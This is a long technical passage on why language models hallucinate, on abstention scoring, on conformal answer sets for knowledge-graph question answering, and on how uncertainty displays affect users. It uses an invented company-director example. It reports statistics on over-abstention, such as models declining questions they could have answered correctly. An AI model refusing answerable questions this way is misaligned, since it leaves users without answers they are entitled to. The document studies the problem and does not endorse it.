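Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models need so much encouragement to abstain because of how researchers grade them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In the withholding rule, this means c is 0, so the threshold is 0 and a model should always answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers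 choose and tune their models by such scores, which tends to favor models that guess.

Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still score better than an abstention when the search fails. The measures used for knowledge graphs have the same flaw. F1 penalises extra wrong names, but abstaining on an answerable question scores 0, the same as a completely wrong guess. Hits@Any requires only one correct name and does not penalise extra names.

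Their 2026 paper tests the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice, and the system abstained if the model judged its two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Correct, normal | Correct, with check | Wrong, normal | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
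| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Measured by accuracy, every model got worse. Measured by correct answers minus wrong ones, every model improved.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule, including the penalty for errors, to each question in existing benchmarks. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they do. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can always decline to answer.

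The strongest evidence against this remedy suggests that models may not follow the rule. The four models above abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they would all have scored higher by always abstaining. Moon tested twelve versions of small open models and found almost no response to the threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded even when the prompt stated how likely their answer was to be correct.

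Moon tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones respond more. The results still suggest that a developer should apply the threshold in ordinary code, outside the model. This guarantees that a higher threshold never produces more answers, but good decisions also require calibrating the scores on questions like the ones users ask. When Moon calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than simply offering the "I abstain" option.

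The effect of better grading on the models themselves is also uncertain. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts the argument about incentives but distinguishes benchmarks that developers use only to choose between finished models from those they also use for training. New scoring rules would directly affect training only where a benchmark serves both purposes.

Penalising errors during training has its own risks. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes earlier reports of an "abstention trap" and analyses how a model's learning signal can vanish once the model is allowed to abstain. But *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

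Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state how sure they want a system to be. A deployed system therefore has to choose that level, c, for them, and questions about drug interactions need a different value from pub quiz questions.

### The cost of abstaining too often

A system that always returns "unknown" is never wrong, but it is useless. Milder forms of excessive abstention are common. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 questions. Telling the models to abstain when unsure stopped them from hallucinating, but both then refused 10 per cent of the questions they could have answered. The sample is small and the models are old. Moon's models abstained on 91 per cent of questions but got 35 to 61 per cent right when forced to answer, so they had abstained on many questions they could have answered correctly.

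Whether extra caution is worthwhile depends on how many questions are unanswerable. Xie and colleagues' prompt with examples gained 13.2 points on unanswerable questions and lost 1.8 on answerable ones. If each lost answer became an abstention, then with c = 1 the prompt is worth using only when more than 12 per cent of questions are unanswerable. With c = 3, the threshold falls to about 4 per cent. Half of the questions in that benchmark were unanswerable, which makes caution look better than it would in most real systems.

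The withholding rule also assumes that leaving out a correct name costs nothing. That is often false for lists, because a user may take a missing name to mean that the person is not a director. If omitting a correct name costs m points, withholding has an expected value of −pm, and the system should show the name when

p > c / (1 + c + m)

With c = 3 and m = 1, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.6, and Tom Berg returns to the list. Someone checking the board for conflicts of interest might set m at 4, since missing a director could be worse than spending a minute ruling out a wrong name. That lowers the threshold to 0.375, and Cole returns as well.

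## Answer sets with a statistical guarantee

The rule for withholding names works only if the scores are calibrated. Conformal prediction does not require calibrated scores. It uses past questions with known answers to set a threshold, then returns every candidate that passes. This prediction set contains a correct answer with a probability that the developer chooses in advance.

### From past questions to a threshold

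The standard recipe, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe it in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the question badly. One minus the confidence score will do.
2. Collect n past questions that the system did not train on, and record the score of the correct answer to each. If a question has several correct answers, record the lowest of their scores.
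3. Choose a permitted error rate α and compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is the kth smallest of the n scores.
4. For a new question, return every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the correct answers to nine past questions scored 0.02, 0.06, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.38, 0.45 and 0.90. With a permitted error rate of 20 per cent, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.45. Subtracting the invented Northgate confidence scores from 1 gives 0.05 for Ruiz, 0.10 for Shaw, 0.30 for Berg, 0.40 for Cole and 0.85 for Petrov. The system returns everyone except Petrov.

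The eighth score is the right threshold if the new question is like the nine old ones. When all ten scores are ranked from lowest to highest, the new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places, so it has an 80 per cent chance of being among the first eight, which puts it at or below the threshold. Nine questions are too few for an error rate of 5 per cent, because k would be 10 and there are only nine scores. The system would have to return every candidate.

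"Like the old ones" means that the questions are exchangeable. If someone shuffled all ten, nothing about them would show which one was new. This holds when all ten are drawn at random from the same users' questions, but it may not hold when nine are collected in January and the tenth in June.

The guarantee holds for any score, however bad. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that random scores would still give valid sets, but the sets would be large random samples of the possible answers. When no two scores are equal, the average coverage (the share of sets that contain a correct answer) is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 500 past questions (n) and a 20 per cent error rate (α), average coverage is between 80 and 80.2 per cent.

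Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Answer Set Prediction for Knowledge Graph Embedding*, applied conformal prediction to link prediction. They note that a system could reach any coverage level by returning every entity in the graph. A useful method must therefore also keep its answer sets small, and smaller for easy questions than for hard ones.

### UAG, an early version for question answering

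Questions in ordinary language are harder, because the answer may lie several triples away and the system also uses a language model. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, knew of no earlier work that measured uncertainty in such systems. Their system, UAG, sets three text-similarity thresholds. The first determines which relations it follows from a node, the second which of the nodes it reaches become candidates, and the third which candidates are similar enough to an answer generated by Llama 3 8B to keep.

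Errors at the three stages can add up. UAG therefore tries many combinations of error rates on the calibration questions, keeps those whose overall error passes a statistical test, and picks the one with the smallest sets. This approach, Learn Then Test, needs a correction for the number of combinations, since some will pass by luck. In their appendix, Ni and colleagues explain that the usual corrections made the sets too large, so they used a heuristic that amounts to no correction. Their theorem therefore does not support the 95 per cent confidence they state for the guarantee.

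The guarantee proved in the paper is also weaker than the one it defines. The formal definition requires every returned entity to be correct, but the proof in Ni and colleagues' published version only limits how often a set contains no correct entity at all. Their own example shows the difference. Asked which religions people practise in Indonesia, UAG returned all four gold answers (Catholicism, Hinduism, Protestantism and Islam) along with "The Religion of Java", a book by an anthropologist, and "The Language of the Gods", an alias for Sanskrit. A third of its list was therefore over-selected, while an earlier system had missed three of the gold answers by returning only Islam.

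### Conformal Path Reasoning

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformal Path Reasoning*, an ICML paper, that setting a threshold at each step of a path breaks the guarantee. In their example question, "Where did the director of Inception study?", if the first step drops Christopher Nolan, no later threshold can bring back his university.

The formal problem is that the new question is no longer exchangeable with the calibration questions. The first threshold depends on all the calibration questions and determines which entities the second step can reach, so each question's second-step score also depends on the other calibration questions. Swapping the new question with a calibration question would change the first threshold, and with it the second-step scores. Learn Then Test could avoid this by measuring the whole pipeline's error on fresh questions, but UAG describes using one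 calibration set for both the thresholds and the test.

Conformal Path Reasoning, or CPR, gives each question a single score instead:

1. Starting from the entity in the question, the system extends paths one triple at a time and keeps the 32 best at each step. Qwen3-8B suggests relations that are likely to lead to the answer.
2. A small neural network helps to score each path, with lower scores for better paths. It trains on pairs of correct paths and near misses, which follow a correct path for part of the way and then take a wrong turn.
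3. For a calibration question, the score is the lowest score of any retrieved path that ends at a correct answer. If no retrieved path does, the score is infinite.
4. The threshold comes from these scores in the usual way. For a new question, the system returns the end point of every path at or below it.

If the questions are exchangeable and the same fixed procedure turns each one into a score, the scores are exchangeable too, even though the paths within one question still depend on each other.

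### Coverage against set size

Lin and colleagues compared CPR with UAG at permitted error rates from 30 to 80 per cent. Coverage is the percentage of test questions whose answer set contained at least one correct answer, and size is the average number of entities in a set.

| Benchmark | Permitted error | Coverage needed | UAG coverage | UAG size | CPR coverage | CPR size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
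| WebQSP | 30% | 70% | 72.3% | 98.81 | 76.8% | 17.77 |
| WebQSP | 50% | 50% | 51.8% | 14.29 | 61.4% | 7.14 |
| WebQSP | 80% | 20% | 25.6% | 1.67 | 50.8% | 1.62 |
| CWQ | 30% | 70% | target missed | – | 76.6% | 23.98 |
| CWQ | 50% | 50% | target missed | – | 58.8% | 11.40 |
| CWQ | 60% | 40% | 42.1% | 120.20 | 50.2% | 8.35 |

At a permitted error rate of 30 per cent on WebQSP, CPR covered slightly more questions than UAG with sets less than a fifth of the size. But raising coverage from 61.4 to 76.8 per cent required sets two and a half times as long. In a harder test, the researchers merged the small graphs for the WebQSP test questions into one with 778,692 nodes. The sets grew to 27.45 entities, and coverage fell to 70.3 per cent, just above the target.

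UAG did much better in its own paper. On WebQSP, Ni and colleagues reported 83.1 per cent coverage with 17.9 entities at an error rate of 20 per cent, which beats CPR's result at a looser 30 per cent. On CWQ, CPR did better than UAG's original figures, covering 68.1 per cent of questions with 15.28 entities at a 40 per cent error rate, against 61.0 per cent with 30.1. The newer comparison ran UAG with a different language model and calibrated on a tenth of the training questions, whereas Ni and colleagues used the whole training set. They had also fine-tuned their similarity model on that set, although calibration calls for questions the system has not seen. It is therefore unclear which method is better on WebQSP.

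CPR's coverage is also suspiciously high. With 283 calibration questions and a permitted error rate of 80 per cent, average coverage should in theory be between 20 and 20.4 per cent, give or take a few points for chance. CPR's was 50.8 per cent. Zhu and colleagues found coverage close to the target in their link prediction tests, as the theory predicts. Lin and colleagues present the extra coverage as a strength, but a better score should make the sets smaller without changing coverage. Unless many scores were tied, probably either the calibration questions were harder than the test questions or the program did not exactly follow the published method. A similar mismatch in the other direction would have pushed coverage below the target.

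### What the set promises

The set for Northgate contains Ruiz, Shaw, Berg and Cole. Only two of them are current directors, and Li Wen is missing, but the set meets the guarantee because one correct name is enough. A system can therefore meet this guarantee by over-selecting.

The CWQ results show how many wrong names an answer set with a guarantee can contain. In the KG-Guard data, the gold sets for the CWQ test questions average 1.9 names. If CPR's gold sets are the same, at least 90 per cent of the names it returned at a 30 per cent error rate were wrong, compared with 72 per cent for Llama-4-Scout without a guarantee.

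Other methods make different promises:

| Promise | Northgate set | Easiest way to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct name | 2 correct names | Add names |
| A high share of all correct names | 2 of 3 | Add names |
| No wrong names | 2 wrong names | Return fewer names |
| A low share of wrong names | 2 of 4 wrong | Return fewer names |

*ConRAD* (2026) controls recall on graphs with missing facts. With 40 per cent of the graph missing, recall fell at most 4.6 points below the target, though the system lost precision on difficult queries when the target was strict. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a guarantee that, with a chosen probability, the whole output contains nothing false, though an empty output would satisfy this guarantee.

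*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) instead aims to limit the share of wrong items among those a system accepts, to 5 per cent for drug labels and 10 per cent for radiology reports. People review the rest. This kind of limit is closer to what most users of the Northgate list would want. However, the method picks the lowest threshold that meets the limit on the calibration data, with no margin for sampling error, so the true share of wrong items could be somewhat above the limit.

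### When retrieval finds no correct path

CPR gives a past question an infinite score when the retriever found no correct path for it, and this limits the error rates CPR can guarantee. If two of the nine past questions have infinite scores, the eighth smallest score is infinite, which makes the threshold infinite too. The system then returns every candidate it retrieved. Its error rate will still exceed 20 per cent if retrieval fails for more than 20 per cent of new questions, because the correct answers to those questions are not among the candidates.

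The proof in the paper's appendix does not cover this case. It correctly shows that a new question's score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. The next step is that such a question must have a correct path, since otherwise its score would be infinite and therefore above the threshold. This holds only if the threshold is finite. If the score and the threshold are both infinite, the score still counts as at or below the threshold, even though the question's answer set contains no correct answer. The appendix allows for an infinite threshold when there are too few calibration questions, but not when too many of them have infinite scores. Lin and colleagues' conference slides nevertheless state the guarantee for any error rate between 0 and 1.

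With 283 calibration questions and a permitted error rate of 30 per cent, the threshold is the 199th smallest score, so the retriever must find a correct path for at least 199 of the questions. CPR's coverage of 76.8 per cent suggests that it did. A 10 per cent error rate would require correct paths for 256 questions, and the paper reports no results for error rates below 30 per cent. Prediction sets drawn from the CWQ subgraphs in the KG-Guard data could not reach 40 per cent coverage at any permitted error rate.

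Two papers on free-text answers handle this limit explicitly. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, calculate the lowest error rate that a system can promise. Their rule for choosing a threshold works only if

α ≥ (failures + 1) / (n + 1)

where failures is the number of calibration questions with no correct candidate. With two failures in nine, the lowest error rate is 30 per cent. The paper's own formula for the minimum leaves out the + 1 on top and gives 20 per cent, at which its threshold rule has no solution. With hundreds of questions the difference hardly matters.

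In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) trains a small classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the right answer will be among the candidates. Average coverage was 74 per cent for the questions the classifier accepted and 65 per cent overall. A graph system could use such a classifier to abstain before it searches. The guarantee would then depend on how often the classifier is wrong. If 15 per cent of the accepted questions have no correct candidate, coverage for accepted questions cannot exceed 85 per cent.

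Retrieval fails less often on benchmarks like WebQSP than in real use, because every question in these benchmarks has an answer in the graph. Real users also ask about people who have no node in the graph, such as Li Wen. The statistical guarantee for a threshold calibrated on benchmark questions therefore does not extend to real users' questions.

### Changing graphs and new kinds of question

Even with perfect retrieval, the guarantee is an average over all questions. Suppose 80 per cent of the calibration questions ask for a birthplace and 20 per cent ask for company directors, and the sets cover 90 per cent of the first kind and 40 per cent of the second. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, which meets an 80 per cent guarantee, but somebody who asks only about directors gets 40 per cent coverage. If directors later make up half of the questions, overall coverage drops to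 65 per cent, even though the system has not changed.

Zhu, Hernández and colleagues argue in *Predicate-Conditional Conformalized Answer Sets for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that uses such as medical diagnosis often need a stronger guarantee than one that holds only on average. A developer could calibrate each relation, such as birthplace or director, separately, but would then need enough labelled questions for each one. Those may not exist for a rare relation in a private graph.

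A changing graph causes a similar problem. New triples add competing candidates and deleted ones remove answer paths, so scores may change over time, but the threshold stays the same until somebody recalibrates it with recent questions. The problem is harder to notice when the graph stays the same while the world changes. If the calibration answers come from the outdated Northgate graph, a set that contains only Shaw counts as a success. Recalibrating with answers from the same graph would repeat the mistake, so the answers have to come from a newer source.

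In their slides, Lin and colleagues list changing graphs, transfer to other subjects and guarantees for particular classes of question as future work.

### Who can use a long list

A list of 18 candidates can help someone able to check them. Lin and colleagues give the example of a patient with kidney disease who takes the blood thinner warfarin, which interacts with both aspirin and ibuprofen. A pharmacist screening for such interactions can quickly rule out a few false alarms, whereas missing a dangerous drug could harm the patient. The pharmacist therefore needs a guarantee about recall, but a set that contained aspirin and omitted ibuprofen would satisfy CPR's guarantee.

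Zhu and colleagues suggest that prediction sets could help show when a doctor can confidently rule out cancer. If there is exactly one correct diagnosis, a 10 per cent error rate means that the sets leave it out at most one time in ten on average, which may still be too often for cancer. If a patient can have several conditions at once, a diagnosis missing from the set may still be correct, because the guarantee only concerns whether the set contains at least one correct diagnosis.

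A set is much less useful to a consumer who wants one answer. *Conformal Structured Prediction* (2024) gives the example of a question about when the building 7 Lincoln Square was completed, for which the standard method returned 1979, 1997, 2007, 2016, 2017 and 2019. The set includes the correct year, 1979, but the reader cannot tell which one it is. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) makes the same objection to prediction sets when a system must give one answer or abstain, and favours controlling the error rate among the answers it gives.

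A consumer product could still use the sets internally, showing the answer when the set has one name and searching further or abstaining when it has many. The developer would have to measure separately how often the one-name sets are right, because even if the error rate across all questions is 20 per cent, it could be much higher among the answers users see.

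## Which signals help users judge an answer

Whether a system returns one name or eighteen, its users have to decide which names to believe. An uncertainty signal is anything in the interface that tells them how strong the evidence for an answer is. The main kinds mean different things:

| Signal | Example | Meaning, if accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging word | "Dana Cole is probably a director" | The system has some doubt |
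| Percentage | "Dana Cole, 60%" | About six in ten names with this score are correct |
| Highlighting | Cole's name in red | This part is less certain than the rest |
| Evidence path | (Dana Cole, director of, Northgate Holdings) | The graph contains this fact |
| Status label | "Ivo Petrov: unsupported" | The evidence neither backs nor contradicts the name |
| Date | "From a database copied on 1 March 2026" | The system has seen nothing newer |
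| Alternative answers | One list for each Northgate company | The question has more than one reading |

### The Northgate answer under three signals

The extractor returned Ruiz, Shaw, Cole and Petrov. The next table shows that answer with a percentage, an evidence path and a status label, using the invented scores from earlier.

| Name | Director today | Percentage | Evidence path | Status label |
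|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | yes | 95% | (Ana Ruiz, director of, Northgate Ltd) | Supported |
| Paul Shaw | no | 90% | (Paul Shaw, director of, Northgate Ltd) | Supported |
| Dana Cole | no | 60% | (Dana Cole, director of, Northgate Holdings) | Unsupported |
| Ivo Petrov | no | 15% | None | Unsupported |

None of the three would warn a user about Shaw, because the graph itself is out of date. Showing the database's date would at least give the user a reason to check.

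The evidence path is the most useful signal for Cole, because a user can see the word "Holdings" in it and work out what went wrong. A score of 60 per cent gives no reason for the doubt, and the label "unsupported" puts Cole in the same group as Petrov.

These signals apply only to names that the system returned, so they don't help the user notice the missing directors, Tom Berg and Li Wen. If the display listed every director triple for Northgate Ltd, not just those supporting the returned names, the user would find Berg. Only a note that the list may be incomplete would alert the user that a director such as Li Wen could be missing.

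### Hedging words and percentages

In an early experiment on hedging by language models, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how people used a model's answers to medical questions when the model expressed doubt. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), the first-person phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the model when it was wrong, and the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

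A year later, *What large language models know and what people think they know*, by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, examined the gap between a model's confidence and its users' beliefs. Villavicencio and colleagues cite the paper as part of the evidence that people rely too much on wrong answers. A signal could narrow the gap, but narrowing it helps only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.

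The largest recent experiment suggests that people follow a signal whether or not it is accurate. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot exchange. The question was about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Some participants saw no signal. Others saw a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording.

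Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence signal, the average ratings were:

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.77 |
| Incorrect answers | 3.62 |
| High-confidence signal | 3.77 |
| Low-confidence signal | 3.62 |

The confidence signal changed the ratings about as much as the answers' correctness did, and both effects were small. The experiment paired high and low confidence with right and wrong answers alike, so the signal carried no information about correctness. The results show that such a signal can influence people slightly, but not how much a reliable one would help.

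The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average when it was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong, and it fell most when a wrong answer had been presented confidently. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious signals may be preferable. But deliberately understating confidence would make the displayed number false. A system can instead keep the number accurate and withhold more answers.

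People also disagree about what percentages mean. In interviews with eight AI users aged 16 to 29, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

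A confidence score is harder to interpret when the answer is a list of names. Suppose a system returns three names, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being correct. On average, 90 per cent of the names will be correct, but the chance that all three are correct is only 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. Neither figure includes the chance that a name is missing. A single "90% confident" below the list could refer to the accuracy of each name, the chance that all the names are correct, or the chance that none is missing, so a score for each name would be clearer.

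### Marking the doubtful parts

More detailed signals do not necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. Each of four groups of 48 people saw a different display:

| Display | Agreed with the model | Final answer correct | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
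|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Diagram with a score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Red shading on uncertain words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

The shading made people agree with the model more often, although half of its answers were wrong. The single score and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers. No display improved accuracy, and the accuracy differences were not statistically significant.

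People also checked answers less with the diagram, as link clicks fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question and web searches from 0.34 to 0.25. The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check. However, the three displays differed both in detail and in how they calculated and drew uncertainty, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of detail. The scores came from GPT-4o mini and were not tested for calibration, and better scores might have had better effects.

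Mei, Liu and colleagues (July 2026) report more promising results from *U-Lens*, a system that helps people decide what to check. It marks individual details and doubtful connections between facts, then ranks them. For each one, it explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check, for example with a web search.

Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each used U-Lens for one text and, for another, a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The texts were biographies, accounts of events and scientific explanations written by Qwen3-8B. Participants had to imagine passing the text to a teammate and could check only five items.

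| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text without an error | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Correct judgements about checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |
| Quality of the final note (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. Nearly every item that people checked with U-Lens contained an error, so anyone who called every checked item wrong would have judged about 97 per cent of them correctly. Participants judged 72.5 per cent correctly, so they often failed to confirm an error that the system had already found.

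The sample was small, and the figures for checks and judgements fit 16 participants better than 18. U-Lens also differed from the simpler display in several ways, so it is unclear whether the ranking, the explanations or the suggested checks helped most. The result still makes sense for long lists of answers, where a user can check only a few names. It is less useful for a list of four directors, since a user could look up all of them.

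### Evidence paths and graph displays

Few studies have tested evidence paths or graph displays with users, and their findings concern trust and preferences more than accuracy. *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025) examined LinkQ, a tool that lets users follow the steps as a language model writes queries to a knowledge graph. Participants sceptical of language models said LinkQ made them trust the answers more. One described watching it find the entry for Wimbledon 2019 and then build a query.

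Seeing the entry can help users catch a linking error, since they would probably notice if the tool had picked the wrong year. But the paper attributes the extra trust to participants knowing that the answers came from ground-truth data in the graph. This is a weak reason for trust, because both the graph and the query can be wrong. LinkQ also relies on the language model to tell the user when a query may have gone wrong.

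Participants in *A Preliminary Roadmap for LLMs as Assistants* (2024) wanted to see which parts of an answer came from the graph, and one suggested that the model could separate those parts from its own knowledge. A system can easily check whether the graph contains a triple for a name, but it can't easily tell whether the model used that triple or remembered the name. "The graph contains this fact" is therefore a safer label than "the model took this from the graph".

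The medical experiment does not show how people would react to real triples. Its diagram looked somewhat like a knowledge graph, with a central claim linked to arguments for and against it, but GPT-4o mini wrote those arguments. A direct test would give people lists that contain wrong names and show them with no signal, with status labels, or with full triples. It would then measure how many wrong names people rejected and how many correct ones they kept.

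### Do hedging words reflect a model's confidence?

A signal should also accurately reflect the state of the system that produces it. A model should therefore use hedging words such as "probably" or "I think" consistently, though not necessarily as people do. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was nearly certain, its users could in principle learn what "perhaps" meant.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets in May 2026. They measured what each hedge meant in three steps:

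1. The model answered questions and hedged where it was uncertain, with at most one hedge per sentence.
2. It answered each question again several times, and a second model checked whether the new answers contradicted the original sentence. If two of ten did, the confidence in that sentence was 0.8.
3. The researchers averaged the confidence of all the sentences in a dataset that used the same hedge.

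If a hedge has a stable meaning, its average confidence should predict the model's confidence in new sentences. The error columns below show how far off the prediction was, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how similar the order of the hedges, from least to most confident, was across datasets, with 1 meaning identical.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Agreement in order |
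|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Hedges had fairly stable meanings within a dataset, but these shifted between datasets for every model. Someone who learned what "probably" meant in GPT-5's answers on one subject could be misled on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors, but its hedges all had similar averages, so "perhaps" and "almost certainly" might differ little in practice.

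The agreement in order is also inflated, because the researchers counted having no hedge as one of the hedges. Excluding that category lowered agreement from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a sentence contains a hedge therefore seems more informative than which hedge it contains.

A better option for a graph system is to choose the wording with ordinary code. The program can write "listed as a director" when the triple exists and "no record found" when it does not. A percentage can come from a score the developer has tested for calibration. Li and Song add that the wording should match what the system did. If the system only put triples in the prompt, the wording can describe the graph as context, but not as verification of each step.

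### Warnings on every answer

One objection to uncertainty signals is that people stop noticing them. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that people often accept wrong answers even though the major chatbots all warn users to double-check. But they also cite a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust.

These findings are compatible, since a disclaimer may work at first and lose its effect as people get used to it. The recent experiments don't test how quickly that happens. Participants saw one exchange in the largest study, eight questions in the medical study and two texts in the U-Lens study.

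A more basic problem with a constant warning is that it is the same for Ruiz and Petrov. It can make people more cautious in general, but it can't help them choose between the two names. Many participants in the medical experiment already knew that models make mistakes, including people who saw no uncertainty display. A signal that appeared only beside doubtful names would give them new information, but if it appeared too often, it would become a constant warning too. Participants in the U-Lens study complained that the sentence labels often marked too many sentences.

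### Unmarked text that looks checked

Selective marking creates the opposite risk, that people will assume somebody has checked the unmarked text. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) name this risk for their own system, which uses a model's internal activations to give each short piece of text an uncertainty score. In their example, a model writes that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in 1901. "Polish physicist" scores 0.08 and "1901" scores 0.81, which is helpful because the correct year is 1903.

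Human annotators judged 18.6 per cent of the pieces in a test to be wrong. After the researchers removed the most uncertain fifth, 10.5 per cent of the remainder were still wrong. Suppose that an interface highlighted that fifth instead. Out of 100 pieces of text:

| | Pieces | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 20 | about 10 |
| Not highlighted | 80 | about 8 |

The highlights would miss nearly half of the errors, and about half of the highlighted text would be correct. To leave only about 14 per cent of the errors unmarked, the system would have to highlight 60 per cent of the text.

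The U-Lens interviews suggest that the risk is real. One participant said that if the system had not marked a sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another worried about overlooking errors elsewhere. But 13 of the 18 participants said that U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct. Marking can therefore help readers notice some errors and lead them to miss others. An interface could state that unmarked text may still be wrong, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, although they did not test whether users heed this warning.

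### Sources that do not support the answer

Users like sources, and sources can help them judge an answer. In a separate experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Warren and colleagues summarise, checking the sources made people better at judging when to rely on an answer, but simply providing sources also made people more confident. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes earlier evidence that citations can raise trust even when they offer weak support.

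The benefit depends on people opening the sources. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95 per cent said they checked answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common methods. But Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment suggests that people often don't follow the links. Interviewees preferred to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim because that takes less effort.

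A triple is a short excerpt, so a graph system can easily show it in full. But Cole's triple looks convincing unless the reader notices one word, so the program could compare the company in the triple with the one in the question and point out the difference. The program should also copy the triple from the database, since the models in Canedo's tests sometimes cited triples that were not in the prompt.

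### Errors that look certain

Scores based on repeated answers make a consistent error look certain, and SPANUQ learned from such a measure. For each piece of text, the researchers compared 20 further answers to the same question and calculated

uncertainty = contradicting answers / (contradicting answers + supporting answers)

If all 20 answers repeated that Curie won the prize in 1901, the uncertainty would be zero and SPANUQ would learn to leave the wrong date unmarked. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The measure is still informative on average, since annotators found errors in 5.8 per cent of the pieces with the lowest uncertainty and 87.6 per cent of those with the highest.

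Comparing the answer with the graph would catch some of these errors, such as Ivo Petrov's name appearing in every sample. But Shaw would pass both tests, so an interface should not present a high score and a matching triple together as proof.

### Design rules and proposals

The experiments support only a few rules, and some of them rest on one study:

- **Measure decisions as well as trust.** In the medical experiment, shading increased agreement with the model without improving accuracy. A developer who measured only agreement would have counted that as a success.
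- **Test a confidence signal before showing it.** People give some weight to a signal even when it is unrelated to the truth, and confident errors cost the most trust.
- **When users can check only a few claims, point to specific ones and explain the doubt.** This saved time and effort in the U-Lens study, but it did not clearly improve people's judgements.

The following ideas are reasonable proposals, but these experiments do not test them on answers from knowledge graphs:

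- Give each name its own score, and explain the number in words, such as "about nine in ten names with this score are correct".
- Write "no record found" for a name without a triple, since "false" would be wrong for Li Wen.
- Show full entity names, so that users can tell Northgate Ltd from Northgate Holdings.
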